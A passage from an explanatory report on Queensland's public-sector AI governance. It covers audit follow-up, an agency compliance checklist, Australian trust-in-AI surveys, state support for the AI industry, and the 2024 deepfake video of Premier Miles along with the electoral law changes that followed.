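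TMR's position is harder to judge because the policy does not require agencies to publish FAIRAs, so it may have completed both on time without publishing them. Stannard said that TMR's Audit and Risk Committee would track progress, so the committee's papers should show whether they were completed. TMR's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, last updated a week after the audit, lists "adoption of AI governance frameworks" and "ethical and safe use of AI" among its measures of success, but gives no targets or dates for them and does not mention the two FAIRAs.

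The auditors do not seem to have returned to the subject yet. Queensland Audit Office's *Annual report 2025–26* (2026) lists 17 reports tabled that year, and the only one titled a follow-up audit is about social housing. QAO also publishes an annual report on the status of its recommendations. The 2026 edition covers audits tabled in 2024–25 and older recommendations that are still outstanding, according to Queensland Audit Office's *Forward work plan 2026–29* (2026), so the AI recommendations would probably first appear in 2027. These status reports rely largely on agencies' own accounts of their progress, although QAO now plans to check the evidence behind a selection of those accounts.

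The second AI audit, *Making the most of artificial intelligence*, is due in 2027–28. It will examine how effectively the public sector is adopting AI and whether this improves productivity and services. QAO plans to audit CDSB and other agencies it has yet to name. Vagg also expects her financial auditors to find AI in agencies' financial processing and audit it there, which could cover many more agencies than an occasional special audit.

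### TMR's next projects

TMR is going ahead with AI projects before its new governance arrangements are complete. In 2026 Paul Hesford, its deputy chief financial officer and digital transformation lead, told an industry event that the department wanted 15 AI projects live by Christmas and planned 15 more after that, iTnews reported. It was also moving to a new version of its SAP business platform with more built-in AI, an example of the route that worried Lister.

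One project, a tool that collates and ranks résumés, had just gone live. Hesford said it raised many ethical considerations and there had been "a bit of pushback from the business". He prefers the term "human-controlled AI" to the more usual "human in the loop" because it means the public servant makes the decision. He learned the term through work with the University of Queensland.

Résumé ranking is a harder case than the cameras, even though it handles far fewer people. A driver the AI flags gets at least three human reviews before a fine, so people check the AI's work before it can hurt the driver. But a low ranking itself hurts a job applicant and, as in the invented grants example, human control means little if nobody reads the lowest-ranked applications. It is unclear from Hesford's description whether anyone reads them, though TMR's FAIRA for the tool, if there is one, should make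 this clear.

### How other states compare

QAO compared Australian jurisdictions in September 2025, and other states may have changed their rules since. At the time, Victoria had an administrative guideline on the safe use of generative AI in its public service. South Australia had a guideline on the limitations and risks of AI and large language models, and Tasmania had guidance meant to give agencies a consistent baseline. Queensland's policy was firmer than these and broader than Victoria's guideline. A rule about generative AI would not cover roadside cameras, which classify images rather than generate content.

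Queensland had mandated ISO 38507, a requirement the 2026 policy has since softened, but unlike some other jurisdictions it had no whole-of-government AI strategy or central oversight body. The industry body AIIA was still arguing for a state AI strategy in June 2026, so Queensland seems to have still lacked one then.

When the committee asked which state had the best approach, Vagg did not pick one and said that each had benefits and problems. The evidence from TMR suggests that a central body reviewing high-risk systems would probably have helped more than the international standard did. TMR went a year without applying the standard, and apparently nobody outside the department noticed until the auditors arrived.

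### How to check whether an agency complies

An official can test an agency's compliance with a fairly short set of requests. QAO's 2025 report includes a checklist for executives and boards, and Guerrero has since written further questions for them. The checks below adapt both to the 2026 policy. An agency that fails any of the first four will struggle to show that it complies. The others test whether its controls work.

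1. Ask for a list of the agency's AI systems and compare it with recent software purchases and upgrades. The policy does not explicitly require a list, but an agency without one cannot show that it has assessed everything.
2. Choose several systems, including one that predates September 2024, and ask for each one's FAIRA or agreed equivalent. If the agency used an equivalent, ask who agreed to it. If it used FAIRA LITE, check that the system is still in a low-risk trial.
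3. Compare the date of each assessment with the last change to the system's model, purpose or users.
4. Ask for the name of the person accountable for each system, and for minutes showing that senior executives considered their arrangements against ISO 38507.
5. Pick one control from each assessment and ask for proof that it operated last month. For QChat, this could be a record of someone reviewing the dashboard and acting on what they found.
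6. Ask how often human reviewers overrule the AI, and whether anyone samples the cases that it sets aside or ranks low.
7. Ask for a recent example of a member of the public challenging a result, and how long the agency took to answer.
8. Read the vendor's contract for accuracy targets, and ask what happened the last time the vendor missed one.
9. Ask how many staff completed the AI training.

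## AI in Queensland outside government agencies: universities, public trust, industry and elections

The AI governance policy binds state agencies, so a company or political party in Queensland can use AI without completing a FAIRA. Most residents probably come across AI more often on their phones and at work than in dealings with an agency. Their opinions of AI still matter to agencies, because people who distrust AI in general may also distrust its use in roadside cameras.

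### University research on governing AI

The state's two largest AI research universities, Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and the University of Queensland (UQ), are both in Brisbane. Some of their work deals with the same problem as the state's policy, which is how an organisation should govern AI that affects other people.

The grants website CivicGraph lists a QUT project on local councils, under the title *Responsible Urban Innovation with Local Government Artificial Intelligence*, with funding of up to $540,530 from Discovery Projects, a federal research scheme. The project's premise is that AI is becoming an integral part of urban services and that urban innovation without responsibility causes more problems than it solves. The listing gives the project's aims but no results. The subject suits Queensland because the AI governance policy does not list councils.

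UQ has had some influence inside government, since TMR's Paul Hesford took the term "human-controlled AI" from his work with the university. Its larger contribution to AI governance is a series of surveys its researchers ran with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, on whether people trust AI.

### How the surveys measured trust

The series began with Australia alone in 2020 and grew to five countries in 2021. In late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the UQ team surveyed 17 countries. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

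*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the 2023 report, is a University of Melbourne study. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey, who led both reports, had moved there. The study surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each country supplied between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents, and the Australian sample matched the adult population by age, gender and region.

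The researchers defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. They asked people how willing they were to rely on a system's output and to give it information. On a seven-point scale, they counted anyone who chose "somewhat willing" or higher as willing to trust AI. They asked separately about the trustworthiness of AI systems, which they divided into technical ability and safe, ethical use.

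In the 2025 study, each person answered about only one kind of AI, assigned at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. The study's figure for "trust in AI" is therefore an average over uses that people view quite differently. Across all countries, 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare, against 42% for AI in human resources. If Queenslanders feel the same way, Queensland Health's software for writing up consultations should meet less resistance than TMR's résumé ranking.

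### What Australians answered

In the 2023 study, 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI, compared with 16% of people in Finland, the lowest of the 17 countries, and 67% in China. Australians rated the benefits of AI lower than people in any other country surveyed did, and 44% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. They had the most confidence in universities, international research organisations and the defence forces to develop and govern AI in the public interest. About two in five had little or no confidence in commercial organisations.

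The 2025 Australian results were more negative on most points. Gillespie and colleagues found that 36% were willing to trust AI and 49% accepted its use. Only 30% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. More people thought AI systems were technically competent (54%) than thought they were safe and secure (41%). A large majority, 77%, supported regulation.

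Trust seems at first to have risen slightly, from 34% to 36%. But the 2025 figure includes generative AI, which the earlier survey had not asked about, and a difference of two points is within the usual sampling error for a thousand people. For a fairer comparison, the researchers recalculated both years from the questions and uses that the two surveys shared:

| Australian average | Late 2022 | 2024–25 |
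|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on AI (out of 7) | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Belief that AI systems are trustworthy (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks (out of 7) | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Belief that laws and safeguards are adequate (out of 7) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Worry about AI (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 |

On this comparison, trust fell while the share of Australian employees who used AI at work rose from 36% to 59% over the same two years. The researchers think that people learned about generative AI's faults as well as its uses through experience with it. That is plausible, but the two surveys questioned different people, so nobody can check whether those who took up AI were the ones who became warier.

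### What a government can learn from the answers

The surveys are most useful to a government as a guide to what would reassure people. In the 2025 study, 83% of Australians said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if there were assurances such as monitoring of its accuracy, responsible governance and adherence to international standards. Queensland already asks agencies for much of this in its policy. But 90% of Australians did not know of any policy or law on AI in their country. Queensland also does not require agencies to publish their FAIRAs, and an assessment can't do much for residents' trust in a system if they never hear about it, even if it makes the system safer.

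People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to whether they will use it. Half of Australians used AI regularly when just over a third were willing to trust it. Opinions also can't show whether a system works. Even if every driver in Queensland trusted the roadside cameras, TMR would still need to find out how many offences the AI misses.

Question wording also makes a large difference to survey results. The federal privacy regulator surveyed 1,511 people for a report published in May 2026, and only 4% felt they could trust AI companies, according to Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026). A minister could quote the 4% as evidence that the public is hostile to AI, or the 36% as evidence that it is coming round, but neither figure is about government.

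In a 2025 survey, the OECD asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that, on average across member countries, 43% were confident that services would be better tailored and 42% that costs would be lower. Only 35% were confident that people would be treated fairly, 34% that agencies would be open about where they use AI, and 32% that personal information would be protected. Thirty-five per cent were not confident about any of the six outcomes. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or did not know.

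Australia scored above the OECD average on all six measures, according to the Australian Government's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*. So Australians can be among the world's most doubtful people about AI and still be fairly hopeful, by international standards, about their government's use of it. The order of the answers is probably more useful for Queensland, because people doubt fairness and privacy more than efficiency, and a FAIRA covers fairness and privacy at length.

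All of these surveys are also national, which limits their use to a state government. Queensland has about a fifth of Australia's population, so the 2025 trust study probably included some 200 Queenslanders. Each person answered about one kind of AI, so perhaps 50 of them were asked about healthcare, which is too few to base a state policy on. CDSB would need to survey Queensland residents to learn how they regard QFACE or the cameras.

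In the 2025 study, 57% of Australian employees had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 59% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Public servants are unlikely to be very different, and few of TMR's staff had taken its generative AI course.

The survey findings call for some caution because KPMG funds the research partnership behind them, and KPMG International and KPMG Australia put further money into the 2025 study. KPMG also advises organisations on technology and risk, so it benefits commercially from a finding that the public wants more assurance about AI. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team carried out the research independently, and outsiders can check much of it using the published definitions, scales and country averages. The finding is probably right, since the OECD answers support it, but a government should not treat it as a reason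 to buy any particular service.

### State support for the AI industry

KPMG, QUT and UQ also backed the Queensland AI Hub, the state's best-known attempt to build a local AI industry. Annastacia Palaszczuk, then the premier, announced it in 2018, saying Queensland had up to eight times more AI jobs on offer than people with the skills to fill them. The hub was to help close that gap, provide shared workspace and attract investment to local AI companies. The government promised seed funding from Advance Queensland, its innovation programme, and relied on private investors for the rest, according to iTnews' *QLD to create AI hub to fill skills gap*.

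The hub launched online in May 2020. iTnews' *Queensland's new $5.5m AI Hub on the hunt for CEO* reported that the hub was still looking for its first chief executive that week. University of Queensland's *UQ a founding partner in new Queensland AI Hub* (2020) said its first task was to use AI during the COVID-19 crisis. A consortium of technology firms, including Max Kelsen and KJR, was to manage the hub. The plan from the start was to mix state and private funds, so it is unclear how much of the $5.5 million was public money.

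The Queensland Government's *Queensland AI Hub*, last updated in July 2024, describes a hub that offered an accelerator for new AI businesses, workshops for executives, office hours, and events run by local chapters. There seems to be no public count of the businesses it helped or the vacancies it filled, so outsiders cannot judge whether it eased the shortage that Palaszczuk described.

It is also unclear whether the Queensland AI Hub still operates. Its website is online and names the state government as a supporter, but lists no date or current events. The latest dated activity seems to be from 2024, when Samantha Horseman of James Cook University won a state research award for a project on AI hubs. Her entry, Horseman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, links to a hub post about the celebration. The hub may have closed since then without an announcement, or it may just have stopped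 updating its website.

Some state support now comes as small payments for particular products. In December 2025 the state gave $50,000 to Clevvi Technology, a Gold Coast business, to build an AI system that helps the Queensland Museum process First Nations artefacts. The museum added $50,000, according to the Queensland Government's *AI innovation to revolutionise preservation of First Nations artefacts* (2025). The sum is far less than the hub's $5.5 million, but the museum will be able to tell whether the system works.

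Queensland's newest innovation plan treats AI companies much like any others. In August 2026 the government released *Ideas into Impact*, a 15-year science and innovation strategy, and said it had committed an additional $22 million to help discoveries reach the market. Queensland Government's *Science and Innovation Strategy to turn Queensland ideas into jobs* (2026) announces an Office of Commercialisation, a service that connects researchers with investors, a ministerial advisory council and a Chief Innovator. The announcement does not mention AI, but an AI startup could presumably use all of these, in competition with startups in every other field.

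### The industry's case for a state AI strategy

*Recommendations on the Queensland Government Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a paper by the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), calls for one strategy covering government, communities, infrastructure and business. The AIIA represents technology companies, many of which would gain from more government spending on AI. It treats the 2032 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Brisbane as the deadline and proposes showcasing AI there for crowd management, transport and translation. It argues that Queensland should by then be exporting AI for mining safety, tropical agriculture and disaster resilience.

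Some of the proposals would fill gaps that the auditors found. AIIA wants a central ethics body to review high-risk systems before agencies deploy them, and ethics officers inside the agencies. It also wants mandatory bias audits where AI contributes to consequential decisions. It cites the federal Robodebt scheme, in which a fairly simple automated system with too little human review caused widespread harm.

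AIIA also wants a Centre for AI Enablement that speeds up adoption without "adding approval layers". A review before deployment would add such a layer, at least if the ethics body could reject a system. The two proposals are compatible only if reviews are few and the state defines high-risk systems narrowly.

The paper reflects the interests of AIIA's members more clearly in its treatment of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human help. AIIA wants the state to treat agents inside established business platforms as lower-risk than standalone ones, because they inherit the platform's access controls and audit trails. An agent that can open only the files its user can open is easier to contain. But access controls do not make a decision fair, and James Lister feared that agencies would fail to notice AI that arrives inside existing software. The FAIRA's questions about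 decisions and human control are just as important for an agent built into a finance system, and the companies that sell such systems would benefit if agencies asked those questions less often.

### The 2024 deepfake of the Premier

In July 2024, three months before a state election, the opposition Liberal National Party (LNP) posted a TikTok video it had made with generative AI, showing the Labor premier, Steven Miles, dancing to a hit from the 2000s. The caption was written as if by a resident whose rent and power bill had gone up while the premier "made a sandwich on TikTok". Miles regularly posted videos about government policy in which he made a sandwich.

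The post carried the notice "Creator has labelled as AI-generated", according to Cyber Daily's *Queensland Premier slams LNP's deepfake TikTok video* (2024). UTS's *Dirty dancing* (2024) pointed out that the label was in the post, not the video itself. Anyone who saved the clip could therefore have shared it elsewhere without the label.

Miles called the video "a very dangerous turning point". He said people knew that photos could be doctored but had learned to believe what they saw in video. He promised that Queensland Labor would not use deepfakes in its electoral advertising. According to SBS's *Fake video of the Queensland premier dancing*, the LNP replied that it had clearly labelled the post, that this was one way to reach young people facing higher rents and power prices, and that Labor had used AI itself. Federal Labor had in fact released a similar video of Peter Dutton, the federal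 opposition leader, on 4 June.

In 2020 the campaign group Advance Australia published an earlier fake video of a Queensland premier, which showed Palaszczuk declaring the state "cooked" at a press conference, according to the University of Sydney's *Experts warn of AI onslaught ahead of federal election*. That video was also openly described as fake.

UTS considered the Miles and Dutton videos fairly harmless parodies, and was more worried that parties would come to treat deepfakes as normal. This seems right. Few voters can have believed that Miles had done the dance, but a party used to making such videos may eventually make a convincing one.

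### Electoral law then and now

The AI governance policy did not cover the video because the state had not yet issued the policy, which applies only to agencies. The relevant law was the state's Electoral Act 1992, which required election material to name its author. At the time, this requirement applied only during the election period, which starts after the formal order for an election, so it did not cover a video posted in July. The requirement would have changed little anyway, because the LNP had openly posted the video as its own.

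Queensland also had no law requiring truth in political advertising. The Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for such laws, argued in *Queensland deepfake underscores need for truth in political advertising laws* that the state should adopt one, as South Australia had in the 1980s and the Australian Capital Territory in 2020. According to Digital Watch's *Queensland premier criticises AI use in political advertising*, Miles saw no need for such a law and relied on his party's promise.

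A truth law probably would not have stopped this video. Such laws cover misleading claims of fact, and a labelled parody of a man dancing hardly makes one. The caption's figures for rent and power would have been easier to test, and the LNP could have written those without AI. A truth law would be more useful against an unlabelled video in which a candidate appears to announce a policy. Susan Grantham, a social media expert quoted by SBS, raised the separate problem that people outside the parties can also make deepfakes. She thought disclaimers were a positive step and wanted platforms to make them more prominent.

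The LNP won the October 2024 election and has since changed the Electoral Act. The aims included fairer regulation of elections and more public confidence in them, according to Queensland Parliament's *Electoral Laws (Restoring Electoral Fairness) Amendment Bill 2025 Explanatory Notes* (2025). Most of the changes concern donations and prisoners' right to vote. Queensland Parliament's *Electoral Laws (Restoring Electoral Fairness) Amendment Act 2026* (2026) does not mention AI or deepfakes.

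Since 19 March 2026, the duty to name the author of election material has covered the whole year before an ordinary general election, so a video like the LNP's, posted three months before polling day, would now have to name its author. This helps voters see who is behind an attack, but it neither requires a label on AI-generated material nor prohibits fakes.

Other states have gone further than Queensland, which does not seem to have legislated against political deepfakes. South Australia's ban on deepfake political advertisements took effect before its March 2026 election, according to the South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Robocalls, AI ads banned under electoral reforms* (2025). New South Wales became the second Australian jurisdiction to legislate against political deepfakes in March 2026, when it passed a law creating two new offences, according to Biometric Update's *NSW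 criminalizes political deepfakes ahead of 2027 elections*.

Voters would probably support a similar law. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 57% of Australians were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections, and 90% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. Queensland's next ordinary general election is due in October 2028. Under current law, a party could apparently post the dancing video again during that campaign without the AI label, as long as it named the author.
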